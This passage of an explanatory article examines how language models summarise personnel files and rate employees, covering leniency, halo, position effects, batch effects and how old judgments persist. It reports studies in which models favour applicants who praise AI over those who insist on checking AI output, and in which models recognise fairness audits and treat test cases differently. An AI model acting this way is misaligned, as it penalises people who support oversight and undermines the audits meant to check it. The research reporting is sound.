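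The main evidence on the other side comes from *Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025), which used 70 short requests, for example for a loan or a job offer, and varied the person's age, gender and background. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both tended to favour women, younger people and African Americans when approving or rejecting the requests. The researchers also had the models summarise the requests, removed the demographic words from the summaries and asked for decisions based on them. Almost all the differences between groups disappeared. On this evidence, summarising is a safer task for a model than deciding. However, the texts averaged only 120 words, and Huijzer and Chen, like Rickman, looked for consistent differences between groups.

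### Why an audit of averages can miss the problem

A model can treat individuals arbitrarily without treating any group worse on average. Suppose a model summarises the files of two equally good workers under two different names, and somebody scores each summary out of 10, with 6 needed for promotion.

| | Score under name 1 | Score under name 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker X | 7 | 5 |
| Worker Y | 5 | 7 |
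| Average | 6 | 6 |

Each worker's promotion depends on the name in the file, but an audit that compares averages or pass rates misses this because both names average 6 and half the workers pass under each.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found this pattern in an experiment with 982,656 summaries of invented résumés. They gave each résumé eight names, suggesting men and women from four racial or ethnic groups, and paired it with real job advertisements. Four models wrote the summaries in a fixed format of three factual sentences and a fourth on how well the person suited the job. The researchers instructed the models to refer to everyone as "they", and almost no summary revealed the name as a result.

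The factual sentences stayed largely the same whatever the name, and average length and tone hardly changed. The fourth sentence usually changed little but sometimes changed a great deal. In one application for a chief executive job, Llama's summary gave the candidate "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" under a Black man's, which sounds more like someone who has already done the job. Pairs that included Hispanic or Asian names were common among the largest changes, but no group consistently gained or lost.

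Large changes can also occur by chance, because a model may word a summary differently when it runs twice on the same input. The researchers therefore ran every version twice and counted a change as large only if it exceeded 95% of the differences between reruns. Changing the name produced large changes more often than a rerun did in the three open models, and about as often in GPT-4o-mini.

To see whether the wording affected decisions, two models acted as judges and scored the candidates' fit for the job from 1 to 10, using Gemma's summaries. The table gives the share of candidates whose scores differed by at least two points across the eight names. It also gives the chance that two of the names would put the same candidate on opposite sides of a pass mark of 6. (If *k* of the eight versions pass, that chance is *k*(8 − *k*)/28, so it is 57% when half of them pass.)

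| What the judge received | Scores differ by 2 or more: GPT-4o-mini / Gemma | Opposite sides of the pass mark: GPT-4o-mini / Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.4% / 8.1% | 5.6% / 2.9% |
| The fourth sentence only | 14.0% / 20.6% | 8.8% / 10.2% |
| The whole summary | 5.9% / 8.3% | 4.4% / 4.4% |

When the judges scored the résumé itself, they consistently gave some groups higher scores than others. When GPT-4o-mini was given only the fourth sentence, it showed no such preference, but scores for the same candidate varied much more. An audit that compared average scores between groups would have passed the setup in which individual candidates' scores were least stable.

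The bottom row is reassuring because the facts in the whole summary made the scores almost as stable as they were with the résumé. The facts helped less in the tenth of cases where the judging sentence varied most in how active and capable it made the candidate sound. Of these cases, 15.2% had scores at least two points apart when the judge received the whole summary, compared with 7.2% when it received the résumé.

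Nghiem and colleagues used résumés that contained no past verdicts, and used models instead of recruiters as judges, so the percentages may not apply to managers who read summaries of real files. But averages can hide large, inconsistent changes in other settings too. Llama 3 passed Rickman's test, which looked for consistent differences between men and women, but its close relative Llama 3.1 was one of the open models that showed such changes in Nghiem's study.

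In 72–88% of the cases where a new name changed the judging sentence a lot, running the model again with the old name also changed it a lot. Most of these summaries were therefore unstable even without a name change, and an employer can find many of them without knowing anyone's race or gender, by generating each summary twice and having a person review those that disagree. If one version of the invented worker's summary says "has struggled with collaboration" and the next says "increasingly collaborative", the file probably doesn't support either.

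### The beginning, middle and end of a long file

Early language models often missed information in the middle of a long input. In a well-known test, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points when the document with the answer was in the middle. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with newer models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They supplied 20 documents with each question and put the one with the answer in five positions. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by only 2.1 points between the best and worst positions, while the small model Qwen3-1.7B's varied by 6.8. Most models still did slightly better when the answer was near the beginning or end. Position had less effect on versions of DeepSeek that reason at length before answering, and these versions often did better because they compared documents that contradicted one another.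 That would be useful with a file in which managers A and B disagree.

*MGAL* (2026), a set of tests on long texts in several languages, found that models were still least accurate with material in the middle of a text when they had to work with single words or whole paragraphs.

Summarising may be harder than either test, because no question tells the model what to look for. Results differ on which part of the input models favour. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that summaries of several news articles were closest in meaning to whichever article came first. In the study of reviews and interviews, Alessa and colleagues found that 4–8% of summaries noticeably favoured the opening third of the text over the middle. With novels, most models instead gave extra space to the ending. Endings matter in novels, and Wikipedia's writers also favoured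 them slightly, but the models favoured them much more strongly when given the full text than when given only the title and author, so position in the input probably plays a part.

For the invented worker, the order of the file could determine whether manager A's 2s or manager B's 4s get more space in the summary. An employer can test this by giving the model the same file twice, once with the oldest review first and once with the newest first. If the two summaries give different impressions, the order is influencing the judgment.

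### The case for reading the whole file

The best argument for letting a model summarise is recency bias, people's tendency to give too much weight to the latest events. A manager who writes a review in December may remember a missed deadline in November better than a large contract in February. A model given the whole year's records has both events in its input. Records can also be too long for anyone to read. Rickman notes that care records often span decades, and that people have suffered avoidable harm because staff did not know about important details in them.

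Current models are fairly good at covering a long text. GPT 5.4's summaries of novels left out 17% of the chapters, compared with 22% for Wikipedia's. Gemini 3.1 Pro left out 24%, and some small models more than 40%. The summaries by both large models focused slightly more on the ending than Wikipedia's did. On average, a sentence in them referred to a point 57% of the way through the novel, against 54% on Wikipedia. If the same happens with a year of work records in date order, the model would add a mild recency bias of its own.

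Careful human writers still produce better summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on material that ranged from science news to European law. Readers who did not know which summaries were human ranked the human summary above any given model's in 66–90% of cases. They found the human summaries more informative and more faithful to the original, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale, but rated GPT and Claude slightly higher for coherence. Busy managers are particularly at risk of trusting a summary because it reads smoothly. The models also kept closer to the original's order than people did, so a summary of the invented worker's file could easily open with manager A's verdict.

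The people who wrote the human summaries in that comparison had worked through the material, though. A manager's memory of the year is much less reliable, and a model's summary could well improve on it. Whether it does in practice depends on how managers use the summary, which studies of the text alone can't show. A direct test would give half the managers in a company a summary of the year with dates, then compare how strongly each group's ratings depend on the last three months of results.

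An employer can correct recency bias within a year without giving the model the whole five-year file. The invented worker's latest two years are the best, and a summary that gave all five years equal space would bring back manager A's opinion when it had become least relevant. The employer could give the model only the current year's dated evidence, such as deliveries, complaints and sales. It could also have the model summarise each quarter separately at equal length and join the results. Alessa and colleagues tested a similar method, which divided a text into thirds, and singled it out among their remedies for uneven coverage. The manager would then see February's contract and November's deadline together, without first reading a verdict from year 1.

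## What happens when the model gives the rating

A model that proposes a rating can make the same mistakes as a manager. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in three studies. The model received little more than a name in the first study, short texts in the second, and a measure of each person's output in the third. Its ratings were lenient in the first two studies and nearly unbiased in the third.

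### Ratings without measurements

The model first rated the 2024 performance of about 500 chief executives of companies in the S&P 500 share index. The prompt gave only the executive's name, the company and the scale, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. It rated about 60% as "Meets Expectations" on an ordinary five-point scale from "Unsatisfactory" to "Outstanding", and hardly ever used the two lowest categories. Managers' ratings follow the same pattern in most companies. The model's ratings alone don't prove bias, because nobody knows how many of these executives really were unsatisfactory.

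Rilke and Sliwka therefore redefined the categories as fifths, so that a 5 meant the best 20% of S&P 500 chief executives and a 1 meant the worst 20%. The model should then have put 20% of them in each category, but it put 0.2% (one person) in the lowest and 3.4% in the next. Its average rating was 3.57, when the correct average was 3.

Ignorance could explain why the ratings bunch around 3, because a rater who knows little about someone does best to guess near the middle. But such guesses would average 3, so the extra half point is leniency. Rilke and Sliwka think the model learned this leniency from its training texts, since people rarely write harshly about business leaders.

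In the second study, GPT-5-mini wrote about 540 applications for three entry-level jobs, each at one of five quality levels the researchers had set in advance. A separate run of the same model then graded them without knowing the level. On the ordinary scale, applications from the worst fifth mostly received a 2 or 3, and those from the next fifth a 3 or 4. The model graded the good ones more accurately. On average, its grades were off by about three quarters of a category. Because the model wrote the applications itself, the bad ones may have been easier for it to recognise than bad applications from real people.

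### Ratings from measured output

The third study reused an experiment in which online workers typed out text from hard-to-read images. Each worker did ten pages of ten images. A human rater saw the worker's result on one random page, along with the average for all workers (42.5% correct) and the spread around it. The rater then estimated the worker's result across all ten pages on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5-mini received the same information.

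One page is a noisy guide, partly because the time limit varied from page to page. The best estimate therefore lies somewhere between the page result and the general average. The model's ratings followed this rule almost exactly:

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × (percentage correct on the page)

A worker with 3 out of 10 on the page got a rating of about 36, and one who matched the average of 42.5 got 42.5. Human raters gave the page about the same weight on average, but individuals differed widely. The page result and the bonus, described next, explained 27% of the variance in the human ratings and 99% in the model's.

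Some raters learned that their rating would determine the worker's bonus. For the same page result, people who knew this gave 9.7 points more, worth about 19 cents to the worker. The same information did not change the model's ratings. After adjusting for how misleading each page was, the model's average error was 8.9 points lower than the human raters' without a bonus and 12.6 points lower with one. Even when the page matched the worker's overall result exactly, people's ratings were off by about 13 points without a bonus and 17 with one, while the model's were off by 4 to 5.

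The model clearly did better, but it was compared with people hired online for a small task, not with experienced managers. The equation also shows that a spreadsheet could have produced the ratings, so an employer with data this good doesn't need a language model for that.

The wording of the scale still mattered. With the same information but the ordinary labels, the model put 56.5% of workers in the middle category. When the categories were fifths, both the leniency and the bunching disappeared. To rate well, the model needed both information about how other people had done and a clear meaning for each category.

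### Which of these a work history resembles

GPT-5-mini thus rated like a lenient manager when given only impressions, and like a good statistician when given measured results and their distribution. Most work history files are closer to the first case, because they consist largely of judgments and cover only one person, so they contain no distribution. Files from call centres, warehouses and some sales teams are closer to the second, at least for the parts of the job that are measured.

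The invented worker falls in between. The file has five years of measured results, but compares them only with the worker's own earlier ones. "Higher than year 4" could describe the best person on the team or the worst. The employer could add the average and spread of colleagues' results on the same measure, and state what share of staff it expects in each category. That would help with the results but not with teamwork, which has no measure to compare.

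Rilke and Sliwka also gave the model no earlier ratings, so their studies can't show whether the model's own leniency would soften manager A's 2s or the 2s would cancel the leniency.

### Strict models and lenient ones

Other models have graded more harshly than people on other tasks. *LLM Judges as Raters* had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000. Eleven were stricter than the human graders, by up to 189 points, and one was more generous, by 30. On English essays, the models' scores were on average 12–31% of the scale below those of two trained raters, who differed from each other by about 1%. The essays came with detailed marking criteria, which may have led the models to look for faults, but the models also differed widely from each other on the same essays.

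An employer that changes models changes its standard. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the Brazilian scores by 133 points, although the essays were the same. If that happened between two annual reviews, the whole workforce would seem to have got worse.

Strictness matters most at a cut-off. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed with human graders but failed with the strictest of the cheap models. Adjusting its scores with 100 human-graded essays brought this down to 10%, but another 16% then passed when they should have failed. A simple check is to keep a fixed set of old cases and rate them again whenever the model changes. Twenty essays were enough to reliably detect four of the five version changes in the study, and the smallest change needed about a hundred.

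Central tendency also depended on the task. On two of the four English essay sets, the models scored weak essays relatively leniently and strong ones relatively harshly, which pushes scores towards the middle. On one set they did the reverse.

### Accuracy and halo

Models can nonetheless be good at telling better work from worse. In *From Text to Insight*, Li, Zhou and Xu compared ratings by models and by people with those of outside expert panels on the 744 pieces of written work mentioned earlier. The best model's ratings correlated with the experts' at .62, and the pooled ratings of several people at .50 (about 38% and 25% of the variance). Pooling removes much of the effect of each person's quirks, so pooled ratings are a higher standard than a single manager's.

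A correlation shows whether the model puts work in the right order, but not whether its ratings are at the right level. The 12 essay graders all had correlations between .47 and .56 with human scores, even though their strictness varied by 219 points. A model could rank a team's reports well and still rate all of them too low. The graders also saw each essay in full, whereas a model rating an employee never sees everything that person did in a year.

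Li and colleagues found a clear halo effect in GPT-4, the oldest model they tested, with a decline of 35.6%. The newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, showed very little of this effect.

Researchers can induce halo by adding one attractive but mostly irrelevant detail. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) did this with ratings of business models by adding a sentence saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed the idea. A famous backer changed the ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points. In a personnel file, a remark that a senior executive "championed" a project could work the same way. Both cues may have some relevance, since successful people may be better at choosing what will succeed, but the executive's support is not evidence of how well the employee planned the project.

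The kind of material also matters. In *Blinded by Context*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues added extracurricular activities and social media pictures to invented job applications. The pictures produced strong halo effects, but the models were better at resisting text, and most work history files are text.

Models don't seem to have more halo than people do. *LLM Judges as Raters* measured halo as the overlap between a rater's scores for separate qualities, beyond what the quality of the essays explained. On one set of essays, the overlap was .19 for the typical model and .36 and .47 for the two trained raters. On another, it was .37, compared with .53 and .59. An earlier comparison in the same study suggested that models had more halo, so the question remains open. Even a model that adds little halo can't remove what is already in the file.

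Asking for all the qualities in one request can also reduce accuracy. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that accuracy fell in seven of eight comparisons. The smaller of its two models became too positive, while the larger one changed much less.

### Why audits of gender and race disagree

Most recent audits of language models for gender or racial bias concern hiring, and they usually change only the name on an application. The results conflict, even about which groups the models favour.

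In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran one of the largest tests of hiring bias in language models. Fourteen models decided whether to invite applicants for entry-level jobs to a phone interview. The comparison by race used 24,024 pairs of applications per model. GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose applicants with typically white names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names, and men 1.9 points more often than women. None of the models released since 2024 significantly favoured white applicants or men. Most favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 points, and women, by up to 5.8. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the newest, showed no significant gap by race or gender. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) also found a preference for women in five models that assessed Japanese résumés, and telling the models to ignore name and gender did not remove it.

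A question about pay gave the opposite result. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate a salary for the male and female versions of each of 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 1–2.8%, although the work history, education and skills were identical.

But the versions also differed in wording. The men's contained words like "decisive" and "technical lead", and the women's contained words like "empathetic" and "people manager". Keita and colleagues separated the two influences in a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models. The masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in four of the eight, where they accounted for between about a third and three fifths of the gap.

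This finding is the most relevant to performance reviews because managers already describe men and women differently, and that wording stays in the file after an employer removes the names. The wording of the criteria can also affect the rating. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of job advertisements and found that inclusive language led models to favour non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit had the opposite effect. Promotion criteria often contain both kinds of language.

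The form of the question might also matter. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) asked 14 models to rate requests for charity one at a time, to rank them and to divide $10,000 among them. The models favoured minority claimants when rating but put some of them lower when ranking. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using five recent models and 40,726 requests, and did not find it. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference. Being first in a list of four moved a candidate up by about 0.11 places, at least as much as any effect of race they measured in the rankings.

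Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models often recognise an audit. When four applications differed only in the names, the models always ranked them as equal and, when asked the purpose of the request, described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Equal rankings of otherwise identical files therefore may not show how a model would rank real people, whose files always differ. The researchers' main ranking test avoided this problem by mixing the names among stronger and weaker applications.

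Some reported differences may be noise. A model's scores for the same file vary a little between runs. The gap between the highest and lowest of six random scores is on average 2.25 times the gap between two, so an audit that compares the spread across six groups with the difference between two runs will seem to find discrimination even where there is none. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found this mistake in an earlier draft of their paper, *AgentFairBench*. After correcting it, they found only small effects in hiring, with candidates whose names suggested white men scoring lowest.

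The gaps from names alone look small in current models, and they don't consistently favour one group. But all these audits keep the rest of the application the same, so they can't detect bias already in the file. The women at the retail chain whose managers underrated their potential would have weaker files than equally good men. A model that gave identical files the same rating would pass all these tests and still rate those women lower.

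### Employees who distrust AI

Models also respond to what an employee thinks of AI. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, rewrote the introductions of 566 résumés in four ways. One version expressed trust in AI, one described using AI without taking a view on it, and one never mentioned it. The fourth showed good knowledge of AI but stressed checking its output and leaving decisions to people. Seven models then chose between two versions of the same résumé at a time.

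All seven models favoured each of the other versions over the sceptical one. If there were no ties, GPT-4o chose the trusting version over the sceptical one about 90% of the time. But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet favoured the neutral version over the trusting one, Gemini by a wide margin. Just mentioning AI usually helped, even for jobs such as chef, where AI has little to do with the work.

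Real differences in qualifications still mattered more than these attitudes. But performance reviews often compare people with similar records, and a self-assessment gives employees room to express such attitudes. Someone who writes "I check everything the assistant produces" may be rated below a colleague who writes that it "transformed" their work, even though checking could well be more useful to the employer. Mao and colleagues reduced the effect with a prompt that separates merit from attitude. An employer could also have the model rate only evidence of results.

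Models express related preferences when asked directly. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that all ten models it tested preferred AI-assisted hiring to hiring by people alone, and also favoured female managers and older workers. These were opinions on general statements, so they don't predict how a model would rate a particular person.

### One at a time or side by side

A manager with five direct reports can have the model rate each one in a separate conversation or put all five files in one prompt. Separate conversations stop one rating from influencing the next, but they also prevent the model from comparing workers. Rilke and Sliwka tested the effect of comparison by having GPT-5-mini rate the same people and applications one at a time, in threes and in fives.

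| | Singly | In threes | In fives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives: average rating (3 is correct) | 3.57 | 3.71 | 3.68 |
| Applications: average error, ordinary scale | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Applications: average error, scale of fifths | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Having the model compare cases spread out its ratings in both studies, but it improved accuracy only where the model had something to compare. Rating the applications in groups of five reduced the error by about a quarter to a third. With the chief executives, the model mostly used the wider range to give more high ratings, and even in groups of five it put only 0.8% of them in the bottom fifth.

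When the model rated applications in groups of five on the scale of fifths, roughly 20% ended up in each category, as they should. This even split is weak evidence that the ratings are accurate, because a rater could produce it by ranking each group and giving out one of each grade. Only about 4% of random groups of five contain exactly one application from each fifth, and a third contain none from the bottom fifth, so even with perfect rankings this rater would miss the true quality by 0.59 of a category on average. The model's average error was 0.53. In a small team where everybody is good, a model working this way could give someone the lowest rating just because they came last.

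Joint rating also makes a verdict depend on who else is in the prompt. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had small open models judge 2,000 social media comments and 2,000 short exam answers, first alone and then in batches of 25. Moving an item to a different random batch changed 11–22% of the decisions, and 6–15% with somewhat larger models. One model marked a correct answer as correct when judging it alone but as only partly correct in two of three batches, each time with high confidence. Overall accuracy hardly changed because errors in one direction offset those in the other, so an employer that checked only average accuracy would miss the problem.

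Both the other items in a batch and the model's verdicts on them affected its decisions. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions, and replacing the other texts changed 9–26%. On an easy task, deciding whether a product review was favourable, a new batch changed only 3–4%. Rating performance is seldom that easy, but a team of five gives the model far less to mix up than a batch of 25.

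An employee may even benefit from being listed right after a weak colleague. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) gave three models the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance, and the other two models showed a similar pattern. Up to 3.4 points of this gap, about half, could arise simply because slightly fewer good proposals remain among the other 29 once an accepted one is excluded.

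An employer that has measured results can have the model rate each worker separately and still get the benefit of comparison. In the third study by Rilke and Sliwka, the model rated one worker at a time but was given the average and spread of everyone's results, so the prompt didn't need to include any colleague's file. A manager could do the same by adding the team's average and spread to each request.

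For qualities that nobody measures, such as judgment or leadership, joint rating may still be worth trying, but the manager would have to repeat it with different colleagues as well as in different orders, for instance by drawing on other teams that do similar work. Changing only the order isn't enough. When Xie and Alanwar took the majority verdict over nine orders of the same batch, more than half of the changes between batches remained, because each item was still judged alongside the same others. If the invented worker gets a 4 in some groups and a 3 in others, the evidence in the file doesn't settle the rating, and someone who knows the work should decide it.

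## How a judgment can grow over successive reviews

When a manager accepts a model's proposed rating, the rating goes into the worker's file, where next year's model will read it. In the meantime, it affects the worker. After giving the invented worker a 2 in year 1, manager A might keep that person off important projects, turn down a request for training and offer a small raise. The worker then has fewer chances to do well, and manager A's year 2 review describes modest results. A model summarises both years, the employer stores the summary with the reviews, and in year 3 another manager or model reads all of it.

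*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), a mathematical analysis of automated decision systems, found that feedback loops can perpetuate a bias, reinforce it or even reduce it. If the rating of 2 had led to good coaching, for example, the worker might have had a better second year than after a 3.

Lauren Hicks, a lawyer for employers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks*, warns that if a review is flawed, every later employment decision "inherits that bias". This is a warning, not a measured result, but one judgment can lower a worker's pay permanently. If the worker gets a 1% raise in year 1 while colleagues get 3%, and everyone gets equal percentage raises afterwards, the worker's pay stays about 2% lower, however high the later ratings are.

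### Expectations that come true

People often perform better when a superior expects more of them, which psychologists call the Pygmalion effect. *Ancient Pygmalion joins contemporary management* (2000) pooled 17 studies with 2,874 adults and found an average effect of 1.13 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person in the high-expectation group would do better than about 87% of the comparison group. The effect varied widely and was stronger in the military, among men, and among people whose superiors had at first expected little of them. This last finding suggests that workers with low ratings have the most to gain from a manager who judges them afresh.

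The effect is probably smaller in an ordinary office, because few of the studies looked at ongoing work and the experiments raised expectations artificially. Real managers' expectations are partly accurate, and an accurate expectation can change the result much less.

*Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) measured a similar effect in real jobs, among new cashiers at 34 French grocery stores. A computer program set the shifts, so the manager a cashier had on a given day was largely random. The managers took a test of how readily they associated North African names with incompetence. When cashiers with North African or sub-Saharan African names worked under a manager who was one standard deviation more biased, their absence rate rose by about one percentage point relative to other cashiers. The average rate was only 1.6%. Under more biased managers,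 these cashiers also scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers.

Across all shifts, these minority cashiers served about as many customers as their colleagues, but under unbiased managers they served 9% more. The average minority cashier ranked at the 53rd percentile for performance overall, and at the 79th on days with an unbiased manager. The likely reason is that biased managers interacted less with them. In a later survey, the cashiers reported little open hostility. The bias test is imprecise, so the true effects may be nearly twice as large.

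This study concerns bias against a group, not the effect of an old rating, but it shows that measured results can depend on the manager. Anyone who reads a file will still treat those results as evidence about the worker. The grocery chain used absences and scanning speed to help decide who got a longer contract. If manager A ignored the invented worker after the dispute, the results for years 1 to 3 may understate what that person could do. The cashiers did better on days with other managers, so at least some of the damage ended when the manager changed.

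### Training a model on old judgments

An employer could also train a model on its past ratings. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested this kind of loop with pictures. Fifty people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but the participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their 5,000 answers chose it 65% of the time, while people who had studied answers from the same participants chose it only 55% of the time.

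New participants then completed 300 rounds in which they answered first and then saw the classifier's answer. They had shown no overall bias beforehand, but their initial answer in each round drifted toward "more sad", which they chose 61% of the time in the last block. The bias did not grow when participants saw other people's answers instead.

The classifier amplified the bias because the answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a bias of three percentage points, it reproduced the bias without increasing it. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it chose "more sad" every time. Performance ratings are noisy too, so an employer that trains its own model on them risks amplifying their bias. Most employers instead give files to a ready-made model, which does not learn from their ratings in this way. A manager with eight direct reports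 also sees far fewer of a model's judgments than the study's participants did.

### Summaries of summaries

Stored summaries can strengthen a judgment even when the worker has not changed. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), which is about AI systems that keep notes on their own work, distinguishes an error's effect on behaviour from its reproduction in new notes. Suppose a summary wrongly says that an employee "has struggled with collaboration". The error affects behaviour if a manager reads it and gives a lower rating. It is reproduced if a model repeats the phrase in next year's summary, and deleting the original comment then no longer removes it.

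Copies can also look like independent evidence. If the model writes a summary every year and each one mentions the comment, the file contains six versions of manager A's opinion by the end of year 5. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when a system remembers its own inferences, a mistaken one such as "complained before" can be treated as a lasting fact about a person, even though it never appeared in any record and requests for correction don't reach it.

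Repeated rewriting can make claims sound more certain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports, half of them chosen because they contained a hedge such as "suggests". Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the sentences more certain in its first paraphrase, and this share rose to 40% after it had paraphrased its own output five times. Certainty fell in fewer than 15% of the sentences for four of the five models, and that share hardly grew with repetition. The exception, Llama 3.3 70B, weakened claims more often than it strengthened them.

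When the models repeatedly rewrote scientific findings, most of the change in certainty came in the first rewrite, so certainty doesn't always keep rising. Changes were much rarer when they rewrote whole radiology reports, at 2–5% of sentences. Nobody has run the same chain of rewrites with human writers. But when the models rewrote scientific findings as news, they changed the certainty in 44–75% of cases, compared with 24% in real news stories about the same findings. This comparison is rough because the journalists had other aims and more information. Instructing the models to preserve meaning and certainty and to invent nothing made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, but around 40% of the rewrites still changed it.

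Dates and plans can also become distorted. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a model recorded that a woman "is actively building" an academy when she only planned to build it. In a personnel file, "we may offer coaching on teamwork" could become "is receiving coaching on teamwork", which sounds like confirmation of a problem. Such errors matter when a later answer depends on the note. Replacing a correct note with a distorted one raised the failure rate of three models by 84 to 93 percentage points.

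Notes can become harmful even when they are made from correct material. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles that it solved perfectly without notes. Its accuracy fell sharply when it relied on notes it had repeatedly condensed from correct solutions. One cause of such failures is that models group experiences with little in common and draw a general rule from them. A model could similarly combine the dispute in year 1 with an unrelated client complaint in year 3 and report a pattern of conflict.

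*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes regularly checking the notes against a record of events that nobody can change. More simply, an employer can have the model write each summary from the original entries, never from last year's summary. This stops errors from building up over successive rewrites, but it can't remove a bias in the entries. *Memory Contagion* (2026) found that an evaluator's bias carries over into later work even when the notes are perfectly accurate, and that condensing the notes can strengthen or weaken the bias.

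### How long a first rating counts

The number of old ratings that a reader uses also affects how long the first one lasts. For illustration, suppose each new rating gives a weight of 0.6 to the past and 0.4 to the year's evidence:

new rating = 0.6 × past + 0.4 × new evidence

"Past" could mean last year's rating or the average of all earlier ratings. The table shows how much of the first rating remains in each later one.

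| Year | Only last year's rating counts | Average of all past ratings counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

In the middle column, the weight shrinks by the same factor every year. In the right-hand column, the first rating counts both directly and through the later ratings it influenced. In year 3, for example, the past is the average of the first rating (weight 1) and the second rating (weight 0.6). That average is 0.8, so the first rating's weight in year 3 is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

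Suppose the first rating was an unfair 2 and the evidence points to a 4 every year. By year 5 the worker's rating is 3.74 if only the previous year's rating counts, and 3.25 if all past ratings count equally. The first case resembles a manager who glances at last year's form, and the second resembles a model that receives the whole history and treats all ratings alike. The unfair first rating therefore affects later ones for longer with such a model. Nobody has shown that models weight a file this way, and an instruction to favour recent years might change it.

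Most employers record ratings as whole numbers, and rounding makes the problem worse. The worker's year 2 rating of 2.8 would become a 3. The year 3 rating would then be 3.4 or less, which also rounds to 3, so the worker would never reach 4. This happens under both rules whenever the past has more than half the weight. An overrated worker can also benefit from rounding, since an undeserved 5 in year 1 would stay a 5. If only last year's rating counted, and it had the 46% weight that the British participants seemed to give the old rating, the worker would reach 4 in year 3.

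So far the evidence has stayed at 4, but a low rating can also reduce real performance. Suppose each point missing from a rating lowers the worker's performance the next year by 0.2 points, through worse projects or less attention. If only last year's rating counts and nothing is rounded, the first rating's weight in year 5 rises from 0.13 to 0.21, but the judgment still fades. For its effect on ratings to grow every year, each missing point would have to lower performance by more than a full point, which seems unlikely in most jobs. An old judgment is more likely to grow because it is copied, loses its hedges and keeps costing the worker money.

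### When a longer history helps

If the model ignores earlier verdicts and averages measured results, a longer history instead reduces the effect of luck. Each year's result reflects some luck, such as a large order that happened to arrive in December. If luck typically moves a year's result by 10% and is unrelated from year to year, it moves a two-year average by about 7% and a five-year average by about 4.5%. The first manager's opinion has no weight, and the first year's result makes up half of the average after two years, a fifth after five and a tenth after ten.

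In that case, giving the model the whole file protects the worker from a bad year or a hostile manager. A person is more likely than a model to skip the old sales tables and remember the dispute. Models can also handle such data well. GPT-5-mini, for example, gave nearly unbiased ratings when it worked from measured output.

The average works best if performance is stable. The invented worker's results rose every year, so a five-year average would understate the current level. An average of only the last two years would be closer, but luck would affect it more. The results must also be comparable. If manager A gave the worker the poorest sales territory after the dispute, the sales figures still reflect manager A's judgment, and averaging three years of them won't remove it. The model would need results adjusted for territory, or at least a note that the assignment changed.

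### The amplification ratio

Whether a model strengthens an old judgment depends on what managers would have done with the same file. Amplification can be expressed as a ratio:

amplification ratio = change in the decision when a model reads the altered file ÷ change when managers read the same altered file

The alteration is a change to one old rating. Compared with managers, the model amplifies the old judgment if the ratio is above 1 and weakens it if the ratio is below 1.

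No published study appears to have measured this ratio on personnel files that cover several years. *From Text to Insight* found a low halo effect in newer models, which is evidence against assuming that models generally amplify, but the finding doesn't concern old ratings. *StaffPro* (2025) describes a partly similar setup, in which a model updates profiles of simulated workers using feedback from simulated observers, each with a fixed bias about each worker's skills. The simulation includes each worker's true skill, which no real file contains, but it has no managers reading the same material.

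An employer could measure the ratio by extending the counterfactual test of the invented worker's file to many files and to managers:

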